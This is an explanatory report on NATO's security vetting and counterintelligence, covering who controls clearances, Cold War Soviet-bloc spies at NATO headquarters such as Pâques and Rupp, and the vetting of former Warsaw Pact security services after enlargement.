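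After a visit, the office records its findings and tracks whether the state corrects the problems. Neither the inspection reports nor the list of their recipients appears to be public. The director could presumably raise a serious failing in the Security Committee, where Portugal has a seat, and the committee could include it in its annual report to the Council, where Portugal also has a seat.

If Portugal ignored the findings, the office could return, give advice and keep pressing for changes. It also supports a security course at the NATO School in Oberammergau, Germany, which might help if the problem was a lack of training. But there is no public sign that the office can fine a member or suspend its clearances. The North Atlantic Treaty has no procedure for expelling a member, and the Council decides by consensus, so Portugal could block a collective penalty. Individual allies could impose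 a heavier penalty by no longer sending Portugal their most sensitive papers.

NATO has more leverage over non-members than over members. It can refuse to share secrets with a partner country that protects them badly, and the allies can delay a candidate country's membership until its security improves.

### Counterintelligence inside the military command

NATO set up a counterintelligence unit within SHAPE in January 1951, according to James Mader's *Diplomat soldiers* (2017), an article based on archival records. Allied Command Counterintelligence (ACCI) does this work today. *Meeting with the Commander of ACCI*, an undated notice from NATO CI COE, the alliance's counterintelligence expertise centre, names Colonel Angela E. Reber as commander. NATO does not appear to publish the unit's size.

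*Strategic, Departmental, and Operational IEW Operations*, a draft U.S. Army manual from about 1997, gives a fuller account of how such a unit works, though some details have probably changed since. The unit's forerunner was both an American army unit and an allied one. It served American personnel as the 650th Military Intelligence Group and the whole command under a separate NATO name. An American colonel led it and answered to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, the general in charge of SHAPE, who had delegated its oversight to a deputy. Its four regional organisations had headquarters in Naples, High Wycombe and Brunssum, and at SHAPE itself. They kept in regular contact with the allies' security services.

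Suppose a clerk at SHAPE in 1997 noticed that a Danish major was taking secret papers home. The clerk could report him under a programme for suspected espionage, sabotage and subversion. Most of the unit's spy investigations began with such reports. The unit would then have to inform Denmark quickly, and one or more allied services would normally join the investigation.

According to the U.S. Army manual, the greatest difficulty in these joint investigations was complying with several sets of rules at once. In the major's case, the investigators would have had to follow the NATO command's directives as well as American, Danish and Belgian law. If Danish law allowed them to read his messages but Belgian law did not, they could not read them at SHAPE.

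The unit also did background investigations for the US Department of Defense, mainly of the department's own personnel and contractors. Denmark remained responsible for vetting the major. For the whole command, the unit searched offices and conference rooms for hidden microphones, and some of its specialists belonged to the supreme commander's personal security team. It also ran operations against hostile intelligence services, always with an ally.

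Allied Command Counterintelligence and the NATO Office of Security also work with the security staff of other NATO bodies. At one NATO agency, the chief security officer is expected to work with both offices on cases involving insiders (people with authorised access who could misuse it).

### Keeping a cleared person out

NATO bodies have the most control over their own rooms and papers. Under the 2008 physical security directive, only people with a suitable clearance and specific authorisation may enter a secure area without an escort. If SHAPE distrusted the Danish major, it could presumably withdraw that authorisation, and he would then need an escort even though his clearance was still valid. Colleagues could also refuse him any document he didn't need for his work.

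Removing him from his post would be harder. He is an officer seconded from the Danish armed forces, so NATO would have to ask Denmark to recall him. Governments also appoint the members of their national delegations. NATO has withdrawn accreditation from members of Russia's mission, but Russia was a partner country, never a member of the alliance.

Eva works for NATO itself, which gives her employer more control over her job, but the Czech government can still force NATO to dismiss her. NATO must end a staff member's appointment if their home country withdraws or does not renew their clearance, according to a note from the law firm Elegis, co-written by Tom Van Achter. The NATO Appeals Board ruled in January 2014 that such a dismissal remains lawful even if the country later restores the clearance.

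If the Czech authority confused Eva with someone else and withdrew her clearance in March, NATO would have to dismiss her. If the authority corrected the mistake in June, she would not automatically get her job back. She could apply to return, and if NATO refused, she could probably appeal to its Administrative Tribunal.

National authorities once had a say even in where NATO staff travelled. Under NATO's 1972 security rules, as revised in 1980, people serving in its commands and agencies needed permission from the head of their organisation to visit countries that posed special security risks. The head needed the agreement of the traveller's National Security Authority to grant permission, but could apparently refuse without it.

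The table shows how the main powers are divided today.

| Decision | What NATO's security staff can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Grant or withdraw a clearance | Report concerns | The parent nation |
| Admit someone to a secure area at a NATO site | Check clearance and authorisation | The NATO body |
| Dismiss a NATO civilian | Advise the employer | NATO, but it must act if the clearance goes |
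| Recall a seconded officer or a delegate | Raise the matter with the person's government | That government |
| Arrest and prosecute a suspect | Share what they know | The states with jurisdiction |

### Protection that does not depend on vetting

Since NATO's offices do not choose who gets a clearance, they need ways to limit the damage a cleared person can do. For paper documents, this is largely the job of the registries. In the United States, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *NATO Sub-Registry* lists the duties of the control points that hold NATO papers under the agency. Their staff keep logs, take a yearly inventory, carry out spot checks and prepare a certificate when someone destroys a document. The sub-registry inspects each control point every 24 months.

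These records are most useful after something has gone wrong. If a paper disappears, registry staff can look up who had it last. If police catch a spy, investigators can list the documents he signed for and warn the countries that wrote them. But if he photographed a paper at his desk and returned it the same afternoon, the next inventory would show nothing missing, and the records wouldn't show what he had heard in meetings.

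The 2008 directive on physical security explicitly aims to deter and detect disloyal staff, whom it calls "the spy within". It divides buildings into areas according to what a person could learn inside:

| Area | Access to information | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | Being in the room amounts to access, for example because maps are on the walls | Cleared and authorised people only, with narrow exceptions for escorted outsiders |
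| Class II | Internal controls, such as locked safes, protect the information | Cleared and authorised people may enter alone; others normally need an escort |
| Administrative zone | Nothing above NATO RESTRICTED | Guards can check people and vehicles |

DKSI lists a later revision of the directive, so some of these details may be out of date.

The directive requires a safe holding COSMIC TOP SECRET papers to have a constant guard, checks at random times no more than two hours apart, or an alarm with guards who can arrive before a burglar opens it. These precautions work better against burglars than against an official who knows the combination, so security staff must change the combination at least once a year, whenever someone who knows it leaves the job, and whenever they suspect a leak.

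Guards at NATO sites must also search people at random as they enter and leave. This makes it riskier to walk out with a folder, but guards could easily miss a memory card, and a search can't detect what someone has memorized. The directive bans mobile phones from rooms that NATO has designated as secure against eavesdropping, and requires trained staff to examine all furniture before it is brought in. NATO also employs technical specialists at its headquarters to look for listening devices and operate monitoring systems.

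Computers make it easier to copy a thousand documents, but a classified network can log which account opened, printed or copied each file, and can alert security staff if an admiral who deals with pensions starts downloading submarine reports. NATO publishes little about how it monitors its own staff in this way. In 1992, the forerunner of Allied Command Counterintelligence started a network security programme that held two seminars a year for allied specialists and helped countries investigate break-ins.

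Such monitoring is weakest against a spy who takes only the files his job requires, because he looks like a conscientious colleague. It could work better at protecting an AI lab's model weights. Few employees should need to copy the weights out of the lab's systems, so almost any attempt would be suspicious.

A log also can't show that someone has new debts or a grudge against their employer. NATO depends on managers and staff to report such things, but an official selling secrets is unlikely to mention the extra income, and colleagues may hesitate to accuse someone they like.

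All these measures are weaker against the people who run them. A registry clerk could falsify the log, and a security officer might know when the next search is and which colleagues are under suspicion.

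## How did Soviet-bloc spies work inside NATO headquarters?

The people in the table below all worked at NATO's political headquarters, which was in Paris until 1967 and in Brussels afterwards. They reported to the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, or to the Romanian or East German services, which passed NATO material to Moscow. According to NATO's *The Cold War*, France cleared the French employees in Paris and the other members cleared their own citizens, as they still do.

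| Person and post | Cleared by | Spying at NATO | How the case came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh Hambleton, economist | Canada | 1956–1961, for the KGB | A KGB agent who had begun to help the FBI | Ten years in prison, London, 1982 |
| Robert van de Viele, library employee | France | 1960–1961, for Romania | A Romanian defector | Eight years, 1970 |
| Georges Pâques, press official | France | 1962–1963, for the KGB | A Soviet defector | Life, 1964; freed 1970 |
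| Francis Roussilhe, documents official | France | 1962–1969, for Romania | A Romanian defector | Treason charge, 1969; sentence uncertain |
| Nahit Imre, finance official | Turkey | Until 1968, for Romania | Allegedly caught photographing papers | Military trial in Turkey; sentence uncertain |
| Ursula Lorenzen, secretary | West Germany | Until 1979, for East Germany | Her own flight | Escaped to East Germany |
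| Rainer Rupp, economist | West Germany | 1977–1989, for East Germany | East German files | Twelve years, 1994 |

### What the clearance checks covered

NATO set the rules for these clearances in document C-M(55)15, first issued in 1955. NATO's *Security within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* gives the text as revised in 1974, so the wording that applied to the earlier spies may have differed. Anyone who would see information classified CONFIDENTIAL or higher had to be of "unquestioned loyalty". Their character, habits, associates and discretion also had to leave no doubt that they could be trusted.

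States had to look especially closely at people who would see TOP SECRET papers or constantly handle large amounts of SECRET material. The same applied to anyone who came from a communist country, had direct or indirect connections with citizens of one, or might be open to pressure. For these groups, states were to use background investigations as fully as they could, which suggests that they could clear other people mainly from records. If a government lent an official to NATO, the investigation could be up to three years old when the official arrived.

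The rules also treated contact with communist countries as the main warning sign after staff had been cleared. Security officers urged staff to report any meeting outside their normal duties with a citizen of such a country. In 1980 NATO replaced "Communist countries" with "countries with special security risks". Petrignani (1980), in *Security within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, explained that some members had asked for the change and that it would also allow NATO to widen the list. But all 17 entries on the list in that document, from the Soviet Union to Yugoslavia, were under communist rule.

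National policies had similar priorities. Canada, for example, barred known communists from its public service and treated defects of character as a separate danger. These checks could stop a party member or someone with a brother in East Germany. A foreign intelligence service could avoid them by recruiting people who had never joined a communist party, or by approaching officials who already had a clearance.

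### A Catholic who supported French Algeria

Georges Pâques's background would have reassured an investigator looking for communists. He was a practising Catholic and had stood for parliament in 1951 for a Christian democratic party. He openly sympathised with those who wanted Algeria to remain French, so people placed him well to the right of his real views. *L'affaire Georges Pâques* (Hautecloque, 2024) describes the inquiry before Pâques's COSMIC clearance as rather superficial. When he joined NATO's press staff in October 1962, he had been informing the Soviets for 18 years.

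Pâques had met the Soviets in Algiers during the Second World War, through a doctor who was a discreet communist. He later said that he decided to help them in 1944, after reading a message in which Britain's foreign secretary ordered General Eisenhower to continue the war against the Soviet Union. Hautecloque considers such an order absurd and suggests that Pâques invented it, fell for a hoax or misunderstood something. Pâques disliked Americans and believed he was preventing a war. Investigators never proved that the Soviets had paid more than a few restaurant bills for him. Time magazine's report of his trial attributed his spying to "sheer do-goodism" and a little intellectual vanity.

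An inquiry that went further back might not have helped. Even one covering ten years, the longest minimum period in NATO's present rules, would have reached from 1962 back only to 1952, eight years after he began spying. It would have covered the period of his monthly meetings with Soviet officers, but it might have missed them because he usually met the officers outside Métro stations and talked while they walked.

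His methods were simple. He took papers out at lunchtime, and his Soviet contact copied them within a few hours. He declined to learn how to spot people following him. He also wrote about 200 character sketches of politicians, officials and journalists, some of which mentioned debts or private secrets that a recruiter could use.

Anatoly Golitsyn, a KGB officer, gave the first clue when he walked into the American embassy in Helsinki in December 1961. He did not know the names of Soviet agents in France, but he remembered documents they had supplied. One was a NATO paper on psychological warfare, written for the French defence staff. French counterintelligence officers narrowed the list of people who could have passed it on to about ten, then to four.

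Pâques had held French defence posts since 1958 and presumably got the paper there. NATO gave him a job ten months after a defector with evidence against him had reached the Americans. Nobody had yet connected that evidence with Pâques, so it could not have affected his clearance.

French officers began following Pâques on 7 August 1963. Three days later he took a train and a bus to the village of Feucherolles, where a Soviet diplomat soon appeared in a car. A police car on an unrelated call drove up with its siren on, and the diplomat fled. The officers arrested Pâques on 12 August, and he wrote a 14-page confession that evening. Searches of his home found nothing incriminating, and Hautecloque doubts that prosecutors could have charged him if he had kept silent. In July 1964 a court sentenced him to life imprisonment. President de Gaulle later reduced the sentence to 20 years, and de Gaulle's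 successor freed Pâques in 1970.

### The Romanian network

Mihai Caraman, a Romanian intelligence officer with a diplomatic post in Paris, recruited or ran several NATO employees between 1960 and 1969. Crăciun and Georgescu (2024), two intelligence students who write under aliases, base their account largely on popular histories, so some of the details may have been embellished in retelling.

Caraman met Robert van de Viele, whose surname has several spellings, at a reception in January 1960. According to Crăciun and Georgescu, Caraman learned that van de Viele was gay, arranged a sexual approach and later used it to pressure him. They also write that van de Viele thought he was helping to prevent a war. But at his trial, van de Viele explained that he had been attracted by Caraman's personality and found him "a very pleasant person", according to The Press' *Spy gaoled in France* (1970).

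If the story of pressure is true, the clearance system may have helped Caraman, because an official who expected to lose his job for being gay could not safely report the approach to a security officer.

Security staff nearly caught van de Viele in 1961. He had left a locker open, and they made checks but apparently did not discover that he was a spy. Caraman's superiors in Bucharest then told him to give van de Viele a camera. This upset van de Viele, because he had thought of the documents as favours to a friend. He resigned that September, but left Caraman a notebook listing his acquaintances at NATO.

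Caraman compared the notebook with NATO telephone directories and chose Francis Roussilhe, who handled documents in the translation office and had worked for NATO since 1952. Roussilhe also sold foie gras to colleagues. Caraman introduced himself as a Greek delegate who wanted to buy some, and paid for it in the headquarters' main hall, which he could enter without showing identification. The orders and payments grew, and eventually Caraman told Roussilhe who he really was.

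Crăciun and Georgescu say Roussilhe supplied about 12,000 documents over seven years, or more than 30 a week. The figure may count pages or short papers, but a large total is plausible. A translation office receives papers on every subject, so need-to-know rules restrict a documents clerk there much less than they restrict someone who plans naval patrols.

According to Crăciun and Georgescu, Romanian officers recruited Nahit Imre in Ankara and passed him to Caraman when Turkey sent him to NATO headquarters. If so, Turkey cleared a man who was already spying for Romania. His post gave him access to contracts and accounts. Downton (1968), in *Philby May Be Behind Big Spy Ring in N.A.T.O*, cited Turkish press reports that he was caught photographing documents in his Brussels office on 12 September 1968. Nine days later he was under arrest on his way back to Ankara, where the government announced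 a military trial. Downton expected the trial to be secret, and the motive and full extent of Imre's alleged spying remain unclear.

Taking documents out of the building seems to have been easy. NATO's first Paris headquarters had a safe five storeys high, with its own lift, so that documents could move between floors without guards carrying them across the building. But according to Crăciun and Georgescu, guards did not check senior officials as they left, because the officials would have been insulted. Hautecloque considers Pâques extraordinarily lucky that no routine check ever caught him, but if Crăciun and Georgescu are right about the guards, he needed less luck than Hautecloque suggests.

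### An economist and a secretary

Hugh Hambleton worked at NATO's Paris headquarters from 1956 to 1961 and gave NATO papers to the KGB. He seems to have acted more for excitement and attention than for money. Investigators reached him nearly two decades after he left NATO, when he was a university professor in Quebec. Canada did not prosecute him, but British police arrested him when he visited London in 1982, and he pleaded guilty.

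Ursula Lorenzen spied because of her relationship with a man who worked for East German intelligence. Her secretarial job in Brussels gave her access to papers on NATO's exercises and crisis planning. She disappeared in March 1979 and later denounced NATO on East German television. A senior official's secretary may see nearly everything the official sees, so Lorenzen's low rank did not indicate how much damage she could do.

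### Rainer Rupp, codenamed Topaz

Rupp's case is better documented than most because he confessed in court and has spoken about it since. *Spy Gets 12-Year Term in Germany* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reports the account he gave at his trial of how he was recruited. In late 1967 he was a 22-year-old West German student active in protest politics. He ate a bowl of goulash and found that he was 50 pfennigs short. A man at the next table paid the difference, and they began to talk. The man later took him to East Berlin, where he signed a pledge to work for the Stasi, East Germany's security service, and began training.

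In a later interview with The Berliner, *The spy who saved the world*, Rupp described how impressed he had been that ordinary East German workers could get an education. He decided to support socialism by spying on its enemies.

He joined NATO's economics unit in 1977 with a West German clearance, after eight years with the Stasi. Even an investigator who looked back ten years would probably have found only student protests, which were common in his generation. The Stasi held the pledge that would have exposed him.

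From 1977 to 1989 Rupp took documents home, photographed them and, every six to eight weeks, left the films at agreed places, often inside cans of Tuborg beer. Prosecutors counted 1,737 documents that he had checked out, about three a week. The count presumably came from the registries' logs, and that rate may not have looked unusual for an economist. Rupp told The Berliner that he could always explain why he had documents in his briefcase.

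The documents included plans for using nuclear weapons, lists of troops and arms, descriptions of NATO's alarm systems and reports on the planned American missile defence. Some were classified COSMIC TOP SECRET. He also passed on NATO's assessments of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, so Soviet officers could learn which of their weaknesses NATO had noticed.

Rupp said that he had received no money for the information, but prosecutors said the couple had received more than $400,000, including funds for a house in Brussels. He could have had a political motive and still accepted money, and the money might have been easier to discover than his politics. A check of his bank records could have raised the question of how a young official paid for his home, if the Stasi had not disguised the payments.

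Rupp's British-born wife, Ann-Christine, was a secretary at the British military mission in Brussels when they met. She helped him under the codename Turquoise from 1972 until she became disillusioned in 1980. She started five years before he joined NATO, so he was probably not her only source of papers. She reportedly also worked in NATO's own security office, which could have allowed the couple to learn about inquiries into spies, including any into him. But the Los Angeles Times' account of the trial mentions only the British mission, so the claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

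German officials knew by 1990 that someone called Topaz had spied at NATO. They could not identify him, because Stasi officers had destroyed or hidden the important files and would not name their agents. In 1993 the government obtained some of the missing files, reportedly through the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Police arrested the Rupps that July while they were visiting Germany, as the Los Angeles Times' *Germany Arrests Top NATO Official, British Wife in Spy Case* reported. On 17 November 1994 a court in Düsseldorf sentenced Rupp to 12 years for treason and his wife to 22 months' probation for abetting it.

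### How the spies were exposed

Most leads came from inside the services that ran the spies. Ioan Iacobescu, Caraman's deputy, feared being recalled to Bucharest and asked for asylum at the British embassy in France in 1969. He described his colleagues' agents, and Belgian police arrested Roussilhe as he left his office with classified papers. Some historians think the network had begun to unravel in 1967, when another KGB officer defected in Berlin, so the discovery of Imre may also have begun with a tip.

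A suspected spy could also be discovered by chance. According to Time, an assistant at a Bonn photo shop developed a film of holiday snapshots in 1968 and found nine pictures of secret NATO documents. The film belonged to Hermann Lüdke, a West German rear admiral who held a COSMIC clearance and had recently been a deputy chief of logistics at SHAPE. He died of a gunshot wound that October, before any court could decide whether he was a spy.

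None of the seven people in the table appears to have been caught by a new clearance investigation. Pâques had been at NATO for only ten months, too short a time for his clearance to come up for renewal. Roussilhe worked there for 17 years and Rupp spied there for 12, so each was probably due for at least one renewal.

This record may make vetting look less useful than it was. If a government rejected a suspicious applicant or quietly moved an official to other work, there would be no trial and perhaps no public trace. Downton reported in 1968 that several NATO soldiers and civil servants, including an American officer, had been moved from their jobs for questioning. The known cases also leave out spies who were never found. They do show that a spy who passed the first check could continue for years unless someone in the Soviet bloc defected or lost control of the files.

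### Did the spies make war less likely?

Assessments of the damage depend largely on whether the writer has war or peace in mind. Pâques gave the Soviets NATO's five-year equipment forecasts and its estimates of Soviet strength. The Independent's *Obituary* of him adds the positions of radars in Turkey and plans for the defence of Berlin. Marcel Chalet, the French officer who arrested him, thought the most important information was how far the Soviets could go in Berlin in 1961, when the Wall went up, before the West would react. Knowing this might have kept the Soviets from starting a war by mistake, but it would also have shown them how much they could take without a fight.

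The argument over Rupp centres on November 1983, when NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials apparently feared that it might hide preparations for a real attack. Rupp and his supporters say that his reports showed Moscow that no attack was coming. The Berliner takes this view in its headline.

The claim has some logic. A government that distrusts NATO's public assurances may believe its own spy, and someone who could read about the alliance's alarm systems might notice preparations for war. But his silence about an attack would have reassured Moscow only if its leaders thought he would have known of one. Very few people would have known of a plan for a surprise attack, and an economist might not have been among them. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert during the exercise anyway. That makes it harder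 to believe he had a decisive calming effect in Moscow, though he may have had some.

Spies and their admirers also have an obvious reason to tell such stories. Pâques claimed to have prevented a third world war during the Berlin crisis and to have received a letter of thanks from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. Hautecloque attributes these claims to naivety and delusions of grandeur. Crăciun and Georgescu suggest that the papers from Caraman's agents convinced communist leaders that NATO was defensive and made them more confident in arms talks. Any of these claims could be partly true, but confirming them would require evidence of what leaders in Moscow read and how it changed their decisions.

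Klaus Wagner, the presiding judge in Rupp's case, considered the opposite possibility and said the information would have been "decisive" if war had broken out. This is also speculation, because the outcome would have depended on much else. But it rests on firmer evidence, since the court knew which documents Rupp had taken. NATO did not know this in the 1980s, so it could not change the plans the other side had read, and its commanders might have entered a war with nuclear plans that Moscow already had.

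## How did NATO check the security services of former Warsaw Pact states?

Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in March 1999, less than five years after a German court sentenced Rupp. Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia followed in 2004, along with Slovenia and the three Baltic states. Until 1989, the security services of the Warsaw Pact countries had spied on NATO, most of them under KGB direction. The new members would clear their own citizens for access to NATO secrets, and many of their experienced investigators had learned the job under communist rule.

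NATO's ordinary checks were poorly suited to this problem. If today's minimum of ten years' history for a COSMIC TOP SECRET check had applied in 2004, an investigation could have gone back only to 1994 and missed an officer's whole career in a communist secret police. A state that wanted to know about that career had to look for it deliberately.

NATO could have added checks of its own. The New York Times' *Bigger Nato, Less Security?* reported in January 1998 that some people had proposed extra screening for the Poles, Czechs and Hungarians who would work at NATO headquarters, but the US administration rejected the idea. A senior official argued that the new allies understood the Russian threat because they knew the Russians, and that any service might contain someone willing to sell secrets. An American intelligence official was less confident. He thought the Poles might well be loyal to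 Poland but wondered how easily someone could bribe them.

### What candidates had to do

The 1999 entrants joined under principles from a 1995 NATO study, which required new members to accept the alliance's existing policies and procedures. Later candidates had a more detailed programme, the Membership Action Plan, which NATO adopted in April 1999. By the time it joined, a country needed "sufficient safeguards and procedures" to protect the most sensitive information. NATO also expected it to set up a National Security Authority, join the 1997 security agreement and, if it was to see ATOMAL information, join the nuclear agreements.

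NATO offered candidates courses on vetting and on the security of buildings, documents, industry and computers, and its Security Committee could meet their officials. Each year the allies gave every candidate a report on its progress. The plan was expressly not a list of membership criteria, so completing it did not entitle a candidate to join, and the allies could admit a candidate that had not finished it.

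Candidates also wrote new secrecy laws. Under Romania's *Law No 182* of 2002, people had to pass a loyalty check before they could see state secrets, and NATO's standards overrode any conflicting Romanian ones. The Romanian Intelligence Service drafted the national standards, subject to the National Security Authority's approval. Bulgaria's *Law for the Protection of the Classified Information*, also from 2002, had a state commission and the security services jointly investigate people who would handle foreign secrets. The services had the files and the investigators, so they were hard to leave out. But these laws gave them a part in protecting NATO's secrets at a time when allies had doubts about the services' own staff.

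The laws could also make those doubts harder to settle. In April 2002, the month it adopted the secrecy law, Bulgaria's parliament suspended the public's partial access to the communist secret-police files, according to *Attacks on the Press 2002*, an annual survey by the Committee to Protect Journalists. So journalists lost one way to find out what an official had done before 1989.

The allies' strongest threat was to delay membership. In 2003 Slovakia's prime minister, Mikuláš Dzurinda, tried to dismiss Ján Mojžiš, the head of the country's vetting office, saying he no longer trusted him. American and British diplomats backed the office, and the head of the NATO Office of Security visited Bratislava during the dispute, according to RFE/RL (2003), a broadcaster funded by the US government. Several thousand Slovaks in important posts still needed vetting. A Slovak commentator warned that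 if the process slowed or lost credibility, the country might not have enough cleared people for its NATO posts and could be partly isolated inside the alliance. Dzurinda eventually got rid of Mojžiš, and Slovakia joined on schedule.

The US Senate had taken a similar approach that spring. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Protocols to the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 on Accession* (2003) noted NATO's concern about how Bulgaria protected classified information, and reported that former secret-police officials held senior posts in Romanian intelligence, but it recommended admitting both countries. The accompanying resolution required the president to report by January 2004 on how far all seven candidates had met NATO's vetting requirements. The director of central intelligence had to compare how well they and existing members protected intelligence sources, both before and after the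 candidates joined.

### How many officers the new services kept

Most of these countries had reviewed some of their communist-era officers long before NATO invited them to join. *Conflicting Paradigms, Dissimilar Contexts*, a 2004 article by Watts in the CIA's journal, is the fullest comparison. Watts advised the Romanian government, and his account is more favorable to Romania than most others.

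| Country | Review of domestic security officers | Officers it found suitable | Former communist-era officers in the new domestic service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | December 1989 to February 1990 | 4,944 of 15,312 | 60% in 1990, 15% in 2003 |
| Czechoslovakia | February to August 1990 | 11,395, or 66% | 14% in 1991, 4% in 1993 |
| Poland | July to September 1990 | 10,451, or 42% | Over 90% in 1990, 50% in 1998 |
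| Hungary | None | – | Still dominant in the early 2000s |
| Bulgaria | None | – | Still dominant in the early 2000s |

Poland rejected more than half of its old officers, but those who passed still made up nine-tenths of the new service. The rejection rate is therefore a poor guide to who worked in the service afterwards.

The reviews had other weaknesses. Many files had disappeared, and the officers under review often knew more about investigations than the people questioning them. In Czechoslovakia, former officers of the StB, the communist security service, held two of the three seats on the committees that made the decisions and 17 of the 23 seats on the expert panel that advised those committees. Officers who failed could often find work elsewhere in government, especially in interior ministries that had no vetting.

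### Poland's military intelligence officers

The Polish review had little effect on the people most likely to deal with NATO. It found only two or three of about 1,000 foreign intelligence officers unsuitable, and nobody reviewed the 1,600 officers in military intelligence. Poland joined the alliance in 1999 but did not dissolve that service until 2006.

Any of the 1,600 unchecked officers who handled NATO papers during those seven years would still have needed a clearance. But the decision to grant one would have been based on an ordinary investigation, by a state that had never examined what the service's officers did before 1990. *The New York Times* described American officials as satisfied that Poland had done enough "house-cleaning", but it is hard to see what justified that confidence, at least for military intelligence.

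### A KGB graduate in the chair

Hungary never formally reviewed its intelligence officers. Until 2002, however, an official who had served in Moscow for more than a year could not rise above head of department, according to *KGB-Trained Hungarian Has NATO Role* (Dempsey, 2008). Sándor Laborc had studied at the KGB's Dzerzhinsky Academy in Moscow from 1983 to 1989. In December 2007, Prime Minister Ferenc Gyurcsány made him director of the National Security Office, Hungary's counterintelligence service. Laborc had failed to win a majority in the parliamentary committee reviewing his appointment, but its vote was not binding.

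A month later he became chairman of the NATO committee where the heads of members' security services share intelligence. The chair rotated every year and it was Hungary's turn, so his domestic appointment gave him the post without the allies choosing him. Some delegations said they had not known about his training.

One Western diplomat thought a phone call from the American ambassador to NATO would have stopped the appointment. An eastern European colleague disagreed, because objecting would have meant questioning the Hungarian prime minister, Gyurcsány, about his own choice. Gyurcsány's office said no ambassador had protested.

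The diplomats whom Dempsey quoted objected to Laborc's training, but none accused him of passing secrets to Russia. Péter Balázs, an economist who supported the government, replied that much had changed in 20 years and that time in Moscow in the 1980s was no reason to sack anyone. That is a fair point about most jobs, but it is weaker for the head of counterintelligence, whose duties would include catching Russian spies, possibly people who had taught him or studied with him.

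The allies could still decide what to tell the committee. A NATO diplomat told The New York Sun (*Nato Post For Ex-Spy Trained by KGB*) that Laborc's presence could lead governments to withhold highly classified material. Any report they kept from the chairman would not reach the other members through the committee either. Laborc's chairmanship was due to last until the end of 2008. *Spooking the spooks* (Spear's, August 2009) reported that he would resign from the Hungarian service that September, and linked this to a criminal investigation of a private security firm.

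### Romania and the Securitate

Romania's communist secret police, the Securitate, was notorious for repression at home. Allies disagreed with Romanian officials about whether its former officers were also a danger to NATO. Travers and Kanterian write that the US government repeatedly asked Romania to remove them from the new intelligence service because of their continuing ties to the KGB. Watts argues that Romania had stopped taking part in joint KGB operations in the 1960s and had set up a unit to catch Soviet spies.

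Watts's own article contains a counterexample. In January 1990 Romania's new government put Mihai Caraman in charge of its foreign intelligence service, and he kept the job until 1992. Caraman had run the Romanian agents at NATO's Paris headquarters. According to Watts, the allegation that he was also a Soviet agent dated from 1979.

Some of the distrust was less well founded. In 1993 Aldrich Ames, who was secretly spying for Moscow, represented the CIA at a meeting of Black Sea intelligence services and accused his Romanian co-host of breaking into his briefcase. The accusation set relations back by several years.

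In May 2002, six months before NATO was due to choose its new members, Romania announced screening rules for intelligence officials. The rules denied access to NATO secrets to anyone proven to have taken part in political repression alongside the Securitate (RFE/RL, 2002). Service in the Securitate alone was not a reason for refusal. The requirement for proof mattered because so many files were missing.

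General Gheorghe Rotaru, the head of military intelligence, said that about 53,000 army personnel who came into contact with NATO officials had obtained clearances over the previous two years. That is more than 100 clearances per working day, so unless the authorities had a very large staff, most of the checks must have been brief. Rotaru did not say how many people had failed, so it is impossible to tell whether the screening kept anyone out.

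Romanian journalists had meanwhile identified nine former Securitate officers in senior posts in Rotaru's own service, all apparently involved in repression. Rotaru conceded that some of the nine had worked briefly outside the defence ministry's structures. The ministry's press office then warned newspapers that "life is short" after they republished a critical foreign article, according to CPJ's *Attacks on the Press 2002* (2003). Threats against reporters also weakened the vetting, because reporters had found officers whom the official process had apparently passed.

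### Bulgaria refuses its own generals

Bulgaria had no early review. In 2003 its prime minister planned to make Brigo Asparuhov, a former communist-era spy, his security adviser. RFE/RL's *Bulgaria* (2003) reports that the American ambassador publicly asked the prime minister to reconsider, and that a NATO spokesman said the matter was of "great interest" to every ally. Asparuhov blamed the objections on political opponents. He said that he had worked with American and European services for six years after communism and that any government could check his record.

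Bulgaria's own state commission made the first public refusals within months of the country joining NATO in 2004. It denied clearance to air force commander General Dimitar Georgiev, the diplomat chosen as ambassador to NATO, and the general chosen as military representative at SHAPE, according to IWPR's *Bulgarian Top Brass Denied Access to NATO Secrets*. The commission gave no reasons, and a refusal does not show that any of the three had done anything wrong. Its chairwoman, Tsveta Markova, said there had been many other cases but gave no number.

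The refusals are good evidence that a national authority could act against powerful people. The commission refused Georgiev even though Bulgaria's president and its chief of the general staff both supported him. The checks also came late, since Bulgaria had already entered the alliance with an air force commander who was not allowed to read its air defence plans.

Some allies remained unconvinced. Dempsey reported that military attachés in Bulgaria's delegation did not receive clearance for a certain level of intelligence after the country joined. A senior Western diplomat, speaking anonymously, told her that anything shared with Bulgaria inside NATO "went straight to Moscow". He offered no evidence, but a government whose diplomats believed this would have had good reason to share less.

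### Party members and party schools

Millions of people in these countries had belonged to a communist party, often to advance their careers. *Portrait of a well placed mole* (Leivat, 2016), an article in an Estonian-Canadian newspaper, claims NATO's members agreed that party membership alone would not disqualify someone in vetting, but that attending one of the party's elite schools would.

The first half of this claim is probably right. Watts says NATO was concerned about people who had taken part in human rights abuses or in operations against NATO, and about people whose allegiance was in doubt. Romania's screening rules also concerned what a person had done. Neither account treats party membership as disqualifying.

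It is doubtful that NATO as a whole barred graduates of party schools. Watts does not mention such a ban, and RFE/RL's description of the Romanian rules does not include one. Hungary's old limit on people who had served in Moscow was national, and it no longer applied when Laborc was appointed. It would also have been odd for NATO to bar the graduate of a party school while a graduate of the KGB's academy chaired its intelligence committee. Individual countries may well have applied such a ban, or treated party schooling as one of several reasons for doubt.

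### Exclude everyone, or judge each person?

Czechoslovakia came closest to excluding every communist-era officer. In December 1990 it decided to remove all former StB officers from its domestic service. Watts estimates that this left the country without an intelligence capability for six or seven years, which it could risk only because Western partners offered security assurances. After the country split in 1993, the Czechs kept the old officers out. The Slovaks staffed their new service almost entirely with former StB officers, and until at least July 1996 they sent officers to Moscow and hosted Russian instructors. Both services inherited the same past, so much of the difference came from decisions made after communism ended.

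Watts thinks a country without such assurances can't dismiss all its experienced officers. A human source often trusts one officer and may stop talking if that officer leaves. New recruits also need someone to teach them. These are good reasons to keep some of the old staff, but not to let them see NATO's secrets. An officer who had spent the 1980s following Western diplomats around Sofia could have investigated smugglers while someone else attended meetings in Brussels. Hungary's limit on promotion before 2002 was a compromise of this kind.

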